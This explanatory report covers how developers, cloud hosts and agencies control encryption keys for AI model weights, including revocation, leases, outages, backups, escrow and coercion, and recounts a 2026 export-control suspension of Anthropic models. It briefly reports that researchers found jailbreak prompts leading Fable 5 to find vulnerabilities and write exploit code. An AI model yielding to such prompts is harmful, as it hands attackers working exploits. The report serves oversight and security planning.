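A rule meant to prevent accidents may also block a key's own administrators. In 2026 AWS published a sample policy that stops anyone from disabling or deleting a key used in the past 365 days. In an emergency, an administrator would have to remove that rule first or revoke the servers' permission to use the key, which the rule doesn't prevent. Rotating the key would not help, since Google Cloud, for example, leaves earlier versions working.

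### Waiting periods before a key is destroyed

Nobody can reverse the destruction of a key, so the hosts build in a delay.

| | AWS | Azure Key Vault | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default wait | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Permitted range | 7 to 30 days | 7 to 90 days | 24 hours to 120 days |
| When the customer chooses it | When scheduling the deletion | When creating the vault | When creating the key |

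A key on AWS stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but it isn't permanently lost until a waiting period ends, which may be up to 24 hours later than scheduled. Until then, an administrator can cancel the deletion. A developer that only wants to block new loads of the model gains nothing from scheduling a deletion, because disabling the key works just as quickly and can be reversed at any time.

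Azure destroys a key in two steps. Deleting the key makes it unusable but recoverable, and purging it destroys it permanently. According to Microsoft, anyone with the separate purge permission can purge a deleted key immediately, unless the customer has turned on purge protection. With that setting on, nobody, including Microsoft, can purge the key early. Azure's file storage requires purge protection for customer-managed keys, so a developer that keeps its weight files there under its own key has to wait at least a week before the key is permanently destroyed.

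Google's 24-hour minimum wait doesn't apply to keys that accept only imported material. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, these can be destroyed with no wait, presumably because the customer can keep its own copy. After any wait ends, the customer can no longer recover the key, but the material may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 more days, according to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*. With the default settings, the material could remain for up to 75 days after the customer orders its destruction. NSA and CISA warn that cloud companies often guarantee destruction only after several months.

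A customer that possesses the key material can act faster. It can delete an imported key's material from AWS on demand and import it again later. AWS can't delay the destruction of a key in an external store, because it doesn't control that key. Once the last copy of the key is destroyed, the files are permanently unreadable.

If a developer schedules the deletion of a key in AWS's standard store, an agency that objects has at least seven days to negotiate or go to court. The agency might get no warning if the developer withdraws a key held in an external store that the developer runs.

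### Why a running model carries on

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When someone attaches the disk to a server, the KMS unwraps the disk's data key, and the server's hardware keeps that data key for as long as the disk stays attached. If an administrator then disables the wrapping key, the server can still read and write to the disk, but the next attempt to attach it fails. AWS says a disk can run for months or years without a request to the KMS, so a developer can't tell from the KMS's log whether a model is still running.

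A loaded model depends on the key even less than the disk does, because its weights are already decrypted in the accelerators' memory. The server could keep answering questions even if it lost both the disk and the data key.

Revoking the key can still stop the model if the host's software responds by shutting down the machine. Hosts differ in whether their software does this, and the result also depends on where the server keeps the weight files.

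| Where the weight files are | What happens to a server that has already loaded the model |
|---|---|
| A disk on AWS | It keeps running |
| A disk on Google Cloud | It keeps running, unless its creator chose automatic shutdown, which happens within 7 hours |
| A disk on Azure | It shuts down; disk reads and writes generally start to fail after an hour |
| File storage such as S3 or Azure Blob Storage | It keeps running but can't fetch the files again |

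On Google Cloud, whoever creates a virtual machine chooses whether revoking the key shuts it down, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*. If the agency creates the machines and the developer controls the key, the agency decides whether the developer's revocation shuts them down. Google Cloud's *EncryptionKeyRevocationAction* lists a similar choice between only blocking new copies of a program and also shutting down existing ones.

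Azure's automatic shutdown gives the holder of a disk's key the most power. Microsoft says the stopped machines won't start again until someone re-enables the key or assigns a new one. A developer relying on this should check whether a machine's administrator could get around a disabled key by assigning another.

The serving software may also keep a copy of the weights on the server's local disks so that it can restart quickly, and withdrawing the developer's key may not block access to that copy. Google doesn't let customers use their own keys on these disks. It manages the keys itself and deletes them when the virtual machine terminates. Until then, the software could crash and reload the weights from the local disk without the developer's key.

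### How long revocation takes

The total delay has three parts:

delay = time to issue the order + time for it to take effect + time until cached keys expire and running copies end

To issue the order, someone has to notice the problem, find a person with authority and, if the key needs a quorum, collect the approvals. In an air-gapped region, they may also have to get a cleared employee into the building.

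The last part can take up to the time the host caches data keys plus one full interval between server restarts. This happens if a server restarts just before a cached key expires, loads the model again, and runs until its next restart.

Cache times vary and are often hard to find. AWS says S3 keeps data keys for a few minutes when a customer turns on the setting that reduces KMS requests. A question in the forum thread *Caching for deleted keys* gives a range of five minutes to 24 hours across AWS's services, but no source.

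Suppose the developer needs two hours to decide to withdraw the key and issue the order, the order takes effect in one minute, and the host caches data keys for five minutes. One server restarts once a week. Another must renew its permission to use the key every hour and erases the weights if the KMS denies the renewal.

| | Weekly restart | Hourly renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the order | 2 hours | 2 hours |
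| Order takes effect | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Cached keys expire | 5 minutes | None, if each renewal goes to the KMS |
| Running copy ends | Up to 168 hours | Up to 1 hour |
| Total | Up to 170 hours 6 minutes | Up to 3 hours 1 minute |

If an order arrives at a random moment, a server that restarts weekly will restart 84 hours later on average. If an agency has many servers that restart at different times in the week, about half will still be running three and a half days after the order takes effect.

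With hourly renewal, most of the delay comes from people rather than machines. A 24-hour cache would raise the total delay to about 27 hours if the software accepted a cached key as proof that it still had permission.

The weekly figure also assumes that the server's operator cooperates. An agency that wanted to keep the model could stop restarting the server, and the delay would have no fixed limit.

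### Four cases

If the developer suspects that an intruder is using the inference servers' shared login to unwrap data keys, it can remove that login's permission within seconds and stop any further unwrapping. Servers that have already loaded the model continue to work, so the agency keeps its service while investigators look for the intruder. But the intruder may still be able to read the weights from a server's memory, so someone also has to isolate the affected machine. Destroying the key at this stage would be a mistake, since NSA and CISA advise organizations to preserve any keys they need to decrypt forensic evidence.

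The end of a contract is usually less urgent. The developer can remove the agency's permission on the agreed date, have the agency or host shut down the servers, and then schedule the key's deletion. Deleting the key makes the files unreadable without overwriting them, a method called cryptographic erasure. It works on every copy that depends on the key, including forgotten backups, without anyone having to find them.

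Cryptographic erasure doesn't erase files that someone has re-encrypted under another key. Google tells customers who want to move a disk off their own key to take a snapshot and create a new disk from it under Google's default encryption. An administrator with the right permissions could do that the day before the contract ended. Copies of a deleted key can also survive in backups. AWS notes that when a key comes from a customer's CloudHSM cluster, backups of the cluster may still contain it, and the customer has to delete those too. To be confident in the erasure, a developer needs a list of the snapshots and key backups, as well as a log entry showing that the KMS deleted the key.

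When a developer finds that a version of its model is unsafe, a week's delay may be far too long, so revocation is useful mainly to stop new servers from loading that version while people shut down the existing ones. If every version's data keys use the same wrapping key, disabling that key also blocks the corrected version. Giving each version its own wrapping key from the start avoids this, and AWS charges only $1 per key per month.

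No form of key revocation affects a plaintext copy of the weights that someone has already made. Revocation only blocks use of the wrapping key, and plaintext weights can be run without that key or any request to the KMS. Even destroying the key leaves the copy unchanged. The developer can still try to recover the copy through a court or the police, but it has no technical means of disabling it.

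### Short key leases

A key lease lets its holder use a key for a limited time and expires unless the holder renews it. With a lease, withdrawing the key takes effect at a deadline the developer chooses, rather than when the server next restarts.

The short-lived imported keys that AWS suggests come close to this, but their expiry only blocks new unwrapping. To end a running copy of a model, software on the server has to do more:

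1. The software obtains the data keys, along with a lease that lasts, say, one hour.
2. It loads the model and erases the data keys.
3. Halfway through the lease, it asks the KMS for a new one.
4. If the KMS refuses, or hasn't answered by the time the lease ends, the software stops taking requests and erases the weights from the accelerators' memory and any local disk.

Other kinds of software can manage without the last step. Databricks, a data-processing company, caches data keys for 30 minutes, after which users can't read or write their documents if the customer has revoked the key, according to company documentation quoted in a reply to tj-cycyota's *How long does customer KMS key get cached on each instance?*. Revoking the key is enough there because users keep going back to the stored data, whereas a model doesn't have to read its stored weights again once they are loaded.

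The KMS can't make the server perform the last step. An agency that runs its own server could delete the check from the software or set the machine's clock back. The developer therefore needs attestation that the server is running the approved software, and that software must use a time source the operator can't alter. Google's connected Gemini product already has something close to a lease, since its confidential virtual machines shut down after 30 minutes without a signal from Google.

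Shorter leases make servers more dependent on the KMS. If a server renews a lease of length L halfway through, the lease can take up to L to run out after the key is withdrawn. The server always has at least half its lease left, so it can keep running through any KMS outage shorter than L/2. A one-hour lease therefore tolerates an outage of up to 30 minutes, while a 24-hour lease tolerates up to 12 hours but lets a revoked model run for up to a day.

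With weekly restarts, a one-hour KMS outage would affect only the servers due to restart in that hour, about 1 in 168. The same outage would stop every server if leases lasted one hour, and all of them would have to reload the weights when the KMS came back. The KMS could easily handle the extra traffic from renewals, since 500 servers each renewing one lease every half hour would send 1,000 requests an hour, and the limit for an external store on AWS is 1,800 a second.

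Leases are harder to use behind an air gap, because the service that renews them has to be on the same side of the gap as the servers. The developer could send in a month's supply of leases by courier, but then it might have to wait a month for a revocation to take effect. An agency may also object to leases, since an hourly lease would give the developer the sort of "kill switch" that Anthropic says it doesn't have.

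### Blocking the service instead

An agency can lose access to a hosted model while the model's weights are still in memory. Whoever runs the service interface, which receives users' requests, can block one login, one agency or everyone. The block can take effect at the next request, with no need to change a key or wait for a restart.

Two events in June 2026 show how quickly users can lose a model. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in the middle of the month, after US officials ordered it to limit foreign access to them. Ten days later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute involving Anthropic. A company can make suspensions like these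 by refusing requests, and a user who gets an error message can't tell whether anyone has withdrawn a key.

Blocking requests is usually the better first response to an unsafe model version on a managed service. It is faster than even an hourly lease, needs no special software on the servers, and can be limited to one dangerous feature or one group of users. It is also easy to reverse if the alarm is false.

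Only a party that controls the interface can block requests. On Bedrock that party is AWS, so a developer would have to ask AWS to block them. If an agency runs the model on its own servers, the agency controls the interface, and a lease may be the developer's only technical means of stopping a running copy. Blocking requests also leaves the weights in memory, so it doesn't stop an intruder from copying them.

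A party that controls both the interface and the key can combine the two methods. It should block requests first, then remove the servers' permission to unwrap data keys, and only then shut the servers down. If it shut the servers down before removing the permission, software that automatically restarts failed servers could load the model again.

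## Outages, lost keys and recovery

A key can become unavailable by accident as well as on purpose. If the key still exists but servers can't reach it, the encrypted weights are intact and will load once someone repairs the fault. If every copy of the key is gone, nobody can decrypt those files again, and the only remedy is another copy of the model. A server may get much the same error in both cases, so staff may not know at first which has happened.

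### Why a temporary outage hurts most at restart

A key outage prevents servers from loading a model but, like revocation, doesn't stop a server that has already loaded one. Servers that crash and restart can't reload the model, and the agency can't add more servers to run it. The outage also blocks failover, in which servers at one site take over from another that has failed. Agencies tend to need restarts, extra servers and failover in an emergency.

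An outage that forces servers to restart can also disrupt the key service they need. On February 7, 2026, a power interruption at one data center in Azure's West US region began an incident that lasted more than 20 hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Microsoft listed Azure Key Vault among the affected services and said customers may have had intermittent trouble authenticating or retrieving secrets. A model server that lost power that morning might have restarted before it could reliably retrieve its key.

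### What the hosts promise

AWS and Google publish availability commitments for their key services.

| Key service | Monthly commitment | Equivalent downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's standard key store, including imported keys | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| Google's KMS and Cloud HSM, requests from service accounts | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Google's KMS and Cloud HSM, requests directly from a customer's application | 99.95% | 4 hours 23 minutes |
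| AWS CloudHSM key store | None | Not applicable |
| AWS external key store | None | Not applicable |

These figures are contract terms, not measurements of past performance. Under AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement*, a customer whose KMS misses the uptime commitment gets credit toward future KMS bills, and normally nothing else. A full-day outage in a 30-day month would earn a credit of 25 percent of that month's KMS charges, regardless of the value of the model the developer couldn't load. AWS pays credits only above $1, so a developer with a KMS bill of $4 or less would get nothing for that outage.

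The way AWS measures availability also suits model deployments poorly. It divides the month into five-minute intervals and counts any interval in which the customer made no requests as fully available. If a developer's servers ran all month without restarting, and so made no requests, AWS would record 100% availability even if the KMS had been down for a day.

AWS makes no commitment for the two custom key stores because it doesn't control all the equipment. For an external key store, AWS makes the customer responsible for keeping the key available and not losing it.

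### Adding up the failures in a chain

A server that depends on an external key store needs the host's KMS, the network link and the outside store to work at the same moment. Suppose the KMS is available 99.99 percent of the time and the link and the store 99.9 percent each. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is:

0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9979, or 99.79%

A year has 8,760 hours, so a new unwrap request could fail during about 18 of them:

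(1 − 0.9979) × 8,760 ≈ 18 hours

The link and the store account for about 95 percent of that downtime. Replacing the host's KMS with one that achieves 99.999 percent availability would save only 47 minutes a year. Adding a second link and a second store with the same keys would cut the downtime from links and stores from about 17.5 hours a year to two minutes, provided the second pair fails independently of the first.

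The 18 hours of key outage cause much less model downtime than that, because most servers don't need the key at any given moment. A server that restarts once a week requests the key 52 times a year, each time with a 0.21 percent chance of hitting an outage, so it would be caught about once in nine years. If every outage lasted two hours, it would then wait an hour on average, making its expected downtime from this cause about six and a half minutes a year. An operator can reduce that further by checking that an unwrap request succeeds before shutting a server down for maintenance. Short key leases remove much of this protection, since running servers then need the KMS too.

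The calculation assumes that restarts and key outages are unrelated. If one power failure stops the servers and cuts the link, every server has to wait until the link is repaired. Failures with a common cause reduce the yearly total because the hours overlap. With these figures the total could fall to about nine hours, but those hours would be more likely to come when the agency needed to load the model.

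### Three outages and what they would have done to a model

AWS's largest outage of 2025 began late on October 19 in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A delayed copy of the program that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB in northern Virginia with no address. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

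Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. AWS restored the database's addresses in under three hours, but by then the software that manages AWS's physical machines had lost many of its leases on them. It tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish, and engineers had no established procedure for recovering it.

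AWS's review doesn't name its KMS among the services that failed. A model loaded before the outage would probably have kept working, but one that needed a new server could have waited most of the day even though its key was available. The service that issues temporary logins also had errors twice, for about an hour and a half each time, and a server without a valid login can't make an unwrap request. Developers could have similar trouble with key leases, because leases that all lapsed in one outage could cause a backlog when the KMS returned.

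Google's outage in Oregon on August 20, 2026 affected an encryption key service. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) traces it to planned maintenance on fiber-optic cables, which unexpectedly reduced the capacity between data centers. The automatic system that should have rerouted the traffic failed, and the remaining links became congested. The incident lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes and didn't spread to other regions.

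Google Cloud's incident history gives a shorter time for each service: 43 minutes for Cloud KMS, 41 minutes for file storage, and 1 hour 16 minutes for the service that checks permissions. A server loading encrypted weights would have needed all three. Google doesn't say what share of key requests failed. It lists no recent incidents for its external key manager service, but a failure in a customer's own key equipment wouldn't appear in that history.

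A connection to such equipment failed on September 30, 2026. Azure's ExpressRoute service links customers' buildings to Microsoft's cloud through pairs of gateways, so that one can take over if the other stops. During an update, some restarted gateways reported themselves healthy before they had recovered their settings. The update then moved on to the second gateway in the pair, so both were down at once. After about half an hour of failed attempts, the gateways reverted to saved settings and reconnected.

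An outside key store reached only through one of those pairs would have been cut off. Microsoft said customers could not have avoided the incident. The incident also shows why the two-minute figure for a duplicated link and store is optimistic, since two devices that receive the same faulty update don't fail independently.

### When the host loses a region

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (a zone is a separate group of data centers within a region). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where the damage exceeded what multi-zone services are designed to survive. Most customers had resumed work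 elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, according to a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

A backup of encrypted weights in another region may not be enough to recover them. AWS's *How do I migrate my Security, Identity and Compliance resources*, which includes advice for customers leaving the damaged UAE region, explains that KMS keys cannot be moved between regions. S3 in one region can't use the KMS in another to unwrap a data key. The customer has to decrypt the data in the old region and encrypt it again under a key in the new one, which requires the old region to be working. Importing the same key material into both regions doesn't help, because AWS doesn't let one such key decrypt data encrypted under the other.

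AWS offers multi-Region keys, which have matching copies in several regions, but S3 treats them as ordinary single-region keys. They are useful to a developer whose own software encrypts the weights before storing them, since that software can unwrap the same data keys in either region. The developer has to create the second copy of the key before the first region fails. Keys in CloudHSM and external stores can't be multi-Region.

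For most deployments, the safer plan is to encrypt a complete second copy of the model in advance, under a separate key in a second region. AWS says it isolates its KMS by region so that a problem in one region can't affect KMS in another. A developer would lose that benefit by connecting both regions to the same outside key store. An agency doing classified work also needs the second region to be approved for the same classification level.

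### Backing up a key

If an agency's HSM burns or breaks, the agency can eventually replace the device, but it can recover the key only from a backup. The kind of key determines who must keep that backup.

| Where the key is | How to recover it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's standard key store | AWS uses its own encrypted copies | AWS |
| Imported into AWS | The customer imports its saved copy again | Customer |
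| AWS CloudHSM cluster | The customer restores a backup of the cluster | Customer |
| External key store | The customer restores the key to its own key manager | Customer |
| Azure Managed HSM | The customer uses its security domain and enough of the private keys that protect it | Customer |

A customer who restores an external key from backup must give it the same identifier as the lost key, because AWS doesn't let customers change which external key a KMS key refers to. A backup of an imported key must go back into the original KMS key. If someone has permanently deleted that KMS key, importing the backup into a new one won't decrypt the old files.

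A fire could destroy both the HSM and a key backup kept in the same building, so the agency needs to keep a backup at another site. Each extra copy also gives a thief another target. Organizations often reduce that risk by splitting a backup among several people or offices, but they then have to reach enough of those holders in an emergency.

Without a backup, the agency's loss depends on what the key protected. If the HSM held the wrapping key for the developer's base weights, the agency can ask the developer for another copy, but if it held the key for a model the agency had fine-tuned, there may be no other copy.

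### When the developer fails or leaves

A bankrupt developer could cut customers off without meaning to, because its keys need people and equipment. If the wrapping key is in an outside store that the developer runs, the key becomes unreachable when the company stops paying for the data center. If the key is in the developer's cloud account, it depends on that account staying open. Google's single-tenant HSM would turn itself off within four months if the developer laid off the administrators who refresh it.

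The agency could negotiate for as long as its servers ran without a restart. It would probably find someone willing to talk, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets and whoever controls them in the bankruptcy would want to keep a paying customer. US bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using intellectual property it has licensed, if it keeps paying, even when the bankrupt company drops the contract. But that right may not oblige anyone to keep an encryption key service running, and an agency that only bought access to a hosted model may not have such a license.

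If the host of a managed service such as Bedrock owns the key, the developer's collapse could have little immediate technical effect. The host would still need the legal right to keep offering the model, and nobody would be fixing the model's faults.

An agency can prepare by using key escrow, in which an independent company keeps a copy of a key and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code. Escrow for a model's key is hard to arrange because nobody can copy a key that AWS generated, and an external key can't be used to recover a data key without AWS's help.

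A more dependable arrangement uses a separate package:

1. The developer encrypts a spare copy of the weights with its own software, under a new key that has no connection to the host's KMS.
2. The agency stores the encrypted files, along with the software and instructions for running the model.
3. The escrow company stores the key and never receives the files.
4. If the developer closes, or fails to provide the service for an agreed number of days, the escrow company gives the key to the agency.

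Neither the agency nor the escrow company can run the model alone until the escrow company releases the key. Afterward the agency has a complete copy that nobody can withdraw, which is a serious drawback for a developer worried about theft or misuse. The developer could require the escrow company to release the key only to attested hardware running approved software, but the agency would then need someone to maintain that software and the list of approved versions.

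The contract also has to define failure narrowly. An escrow company can verify a bankruptcy because it is a public legal event. But if the developer ends the relationship deliberately, it may intend to withdraw the model, and releasing the key from escrow would defeat that intention. The agency's recovery plan for a deliberate break is therefore mostly to move to another model, with enough notice to test it and enough control over its own data to take that data along.

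### Rehearsing a recovery

A power failure at one of Google's London data centers shows how backup equipment can fail when nobody has tested it under the right conditions. Google Cloud found problems during a generator test on October 14, 2026, and disconnected one of the site's two power feeds for repairs. Six days later, an underground cable fault cut the other feed. The backup generators did not start because their controller still detected voltage on the disconnected feed and registered the site as powered. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours.

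Some customers tried to move their work to other zones and failed, partly because those zones had run short of capacity. Cloud KMS was not on Google's list of affected services. An agency with its key and encrypted weights ready in another zone could still have found no free accelerators to load them on. Google has since updated its emergency procedure and has staff practice it twice per shift.

A recovery rehearsal for a model deployment should start with the key. Staff restore the backup to a spare HSM, unwrap an old data key, decrypt one weight file and check it against a known fingerprint. They can do this without touching the live service, and it would reveal an incomplete backup or a wrong identifier. They should then load the whole model on the servers they would use in an emergency, with the main site's key and network link blocked. This second test takes more effort but shows how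 long recovery takes and whether the recovery site depends on something at the main site, such as a login service.

Rehearsing with some of the usual people absent is also useful. If only one administrator knows where the backup is, the agency's recovery plan fails when that person is on leave.

### When a fresh copy is enough

Losing a key to base weights is usually tolerable because the developer has its own copy of the model. The developer can encrypt the weights again under new data keys and a new wrapping key, then send the files to the host. Sending a terabyte takes about two hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 gigabits per second it takes about 13 minutes, and approving the transfer may well take longer than that.

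A developer that can redeploy the model from its own copy of the weights may reasonably keep fewer backups of the deployment's key, since losing the key would cause a delay of a few hours, while leaking it could expose the model to theft. The developer needs to keep the exact version the agency uses, because a newer version might behave differently and need fresh testing and approval.

An isolated site can't rely on getting a new copy quickly, because someone has to carry it in, and the site may need to inspect the storage device and check the files before connecting it to a classified network. If the key is lost in a crisis, roads may be closed or the developer's cleared staff may be elsewhere. Such a site needs a tested backup key within reach, even though a second copy of the key makes theft somewhat easier.

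The developer can't replace an agency's fine-tuned model unless it or the host has kept another usable copy. The agency might be able to retrain the model on its original data, but it would need the same base version, which the host may have retired. The result is also unlikely to be identical, so the agency would have to repeat its tests. Bedrock doesn't let the agency keep its own copy of the fine-tuned files. If one key protects both the model and the training data, losing that key makes both unreadable. The agency should keep a second copy of the training data under a different key, and a record of the settings it used.

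## Coercion of a key holder, and keys split between parties

Coercion of a key holder is pressure to decrypt, to refuse to decrypt, or to hand over the key. A court can apply it with a warrant, a government with an export rule, an employer with an instruction to staff, and a criminal with a threat or a bribe. The holder can lose control of the key this way even if it is intact, backed up and online.

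The damage depends on what the key holder is forced to do. A holder that decrypts under orders may release a complete copy of the weights, but it still has the key and can refuse the next request. If the holder is forced to refuse decryption, the agency loses access to the model at the next restart, but the holder can restore it once the pressure ends. A holder that surrenders the key can no longer control who decrypts any copy of the files it protects, and winning in court a year later won't make the key secret again.

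### How each party fares under pressure

| | Pressure to decrypt | Pressure to refuse | Pressure to hand over the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Works, and the developer also has a readable copy elsewhere | Works if the servers need its permission to load | Works if it possesses the key material |
| Host | Works if its software may use the key | Works, since it can turn off the KMS or the servers | Fails if the key can't leave the HSM |
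| Agency | Works if its servers may use the key | Works on its own deployment | Works if it possesses the key material |

A government that wants the weights has little reason to seek a key in an agency's cloud, because it can order the developer to produce the copy it kept from training. No arrangement of keys in the cloud prevents that. Within a deployment, pressure on the developer to decrypt would more likely mean forcing it to keep approving loads of the weights for an agency that the developer wanted to cut off. The US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was pressure of this general kind.

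A host whose HSM never releases keys can resist a demand for the key because its staff have nothing to hand over. A court could still order the host to use the key. Unlike handing over the key, using it requires the host's continued cooperation, normally leaves a log entry, and stops if a higher court reverses the order.

An agency's administrators are employees, and their superiors can instruct them to stop using a model, as the Department of War did when it moved its work off Claude. Any group of administrators inside one organization has the same weakness. A company that requires three of its five administrators to approve a change is fairly safe from one dishonest administrator, but all five have the same boss, who could instruct them to approve it.

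A criminal can't issue orders, so they have to find and threaten enough people. Requiring several approvals helps more here, particularly if the approvers work in different places and outsiders don't know who they are. A criminal may also threaten to destroy a key unless the developer pays, but the hosts' waiting periods before deletion weaken that threat.

### Microsoft and the BitLocker keys

Microsoft's BitLocker encrypts the whole drive of a Windows computer, and users can store the drive's recovery key in Microsoft's cloud in case they are locked out. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in an investigation of alleged pandemic unemployment fraud in Guam, and Microsoft gave it the recovery keys for three laptops, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. Forbes first reported the story. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly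 Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes it as the first known case of Microsoft giving these keys to law enforcement.

Microsoft says it gets about 20 such requests a year. It complies when the order is valid and it has the key, but in many cases the user never stored the key with Microsoft, so it can't help. The result of a valid order therefore depends on where the user saved the key.

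In a reader comment on Schneier's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026), Vesselin Bontchev argues that storing the keys on Microsoft's servers is less of a problem than storing them there unencrypted, when Microsoft could have encrypted each one with a key in the laptop's security chip. But then somebody whose laptop had died couldn't use the recovery key, and that is one reason people want one. A developer or agency could more easily manage this drawback. Azure Managed HSM already works on roughly Bontchev's principle, since Microsoft can't rebuild a customer's HSM without private keys that the customer created.

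The FBI already had the three laptops and lacked only the keys. A model's host stores the encrypted weights, so if it also owns the wrapping key, a single order to the host could obtain both the weights and the ability to decrypt them. If the key were kept in an outside store, the same order would get the encrypted files and whatever the host could still read in its servers' memory.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

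The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Its central provision, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a cloud company to disclose customers' communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control," whether they are inside or outside the United States. Two years earlier, an appeals court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to produce data it stored in Ireland. The government's appeal was before the Supreme Court when the Act made the case moot.

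Ownership doesn't affect this duty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that the test is whether the provider possesses or controls the data. A developer's ownership of its weights therefore would not, by itself, exempt them from an order served on the host.

Several limits make such an order unlikely. Investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of an account, and an independent judge must find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. Model weights would rarely be such evidence, and the law firm Osler says the same about trade secrets and other intellectual property in general. The department also advises prosecutors to approach the business that owns an account before they approach its cloud provider, if that is practical and won't harm the investigation.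 A developer would then usually learn of the demand and could contest it.

If prosecutors do go to the provider, the provider may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it. The department's policy generally limits such gag orders to a year. A provider can also ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with another country's law, according to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*.

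The Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt anything, but it doesn't stop a provider from helping, and it leaves each country free to set its own rules on decryption. Britain reportedly used its own law to order Apple to redesign its end-to-end encryption so that Apple could keep answering lawful demands for data. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that the order barred Apple from telling anyone about it, including the US government.

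A host that truthfully tells a court it cannot decrypt a customer's files may therefore be safe only until a government orders it to build a way to do so. Microsoft's Managed HSM relies on code signed by Microsoft to keep Microsoft out, so a government could exploit that weakness by ordering the company to sign different code. Whether such an order succeeded would depend on the country's law and on how long the host could fight it.

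The Act's reach is a more practical worry for an agency outside the United States. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded in an opinion for Germany's Interior Ministry that US authorities have far-reaching access to cloud data in Europe, according to Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. At a French Senate hearing in June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, was asked under oath to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to the trade news site PPC Land.

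Such an agency could encrypt its stored records under a key that it alone holds, and a host ordered to hand them over would then produce unreadable files. But holding the key would not make an American company keep supplying a model.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners in cyberdefense.

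Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the deadline was 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported the shutdown about seven hours after the letter arrived.

The government worried that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe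 models through a fair and transparent legal process, but argued that this order didn't meet that standard.

Anthropic complied with the legal order by closing access to the models, so nobody had to seize an encryption key. One letter to Anthropic was also enough to get the models removed from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which other companies run. AWS presumably switched the models off on Bedrock after hearing from Anthropic.

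The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, though it needed more time to restore it on the three outside clouds.

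By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing capacity for government testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily before the order.

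HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and suggests that cooperating may get a company better results than suing. Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued.

Having a different party hold the key probably would not have kept the models available on a managed service. The agency's key would still have decrypted the files, but the host would have rejected users' requests anyway. An agency with the weights, the key and its own servers could have kept running the models, at least technically. It might even have complied with the order more easily than Anthropic could, because access to a classified network already requires a citizenship check.

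Hosts can come under the same pressure. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their service, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defense research institute. The promise is useful, but a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 90 minutes, and the customer may have no service in the meantime.

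### How k-of-n control works

If one key holder can decrypt a model alone, a coercer has to pressure only that holder. An owner can make this harder with k-of-n control, which splits the key into n shares so that any k holders can use it together but fewer than k can't.

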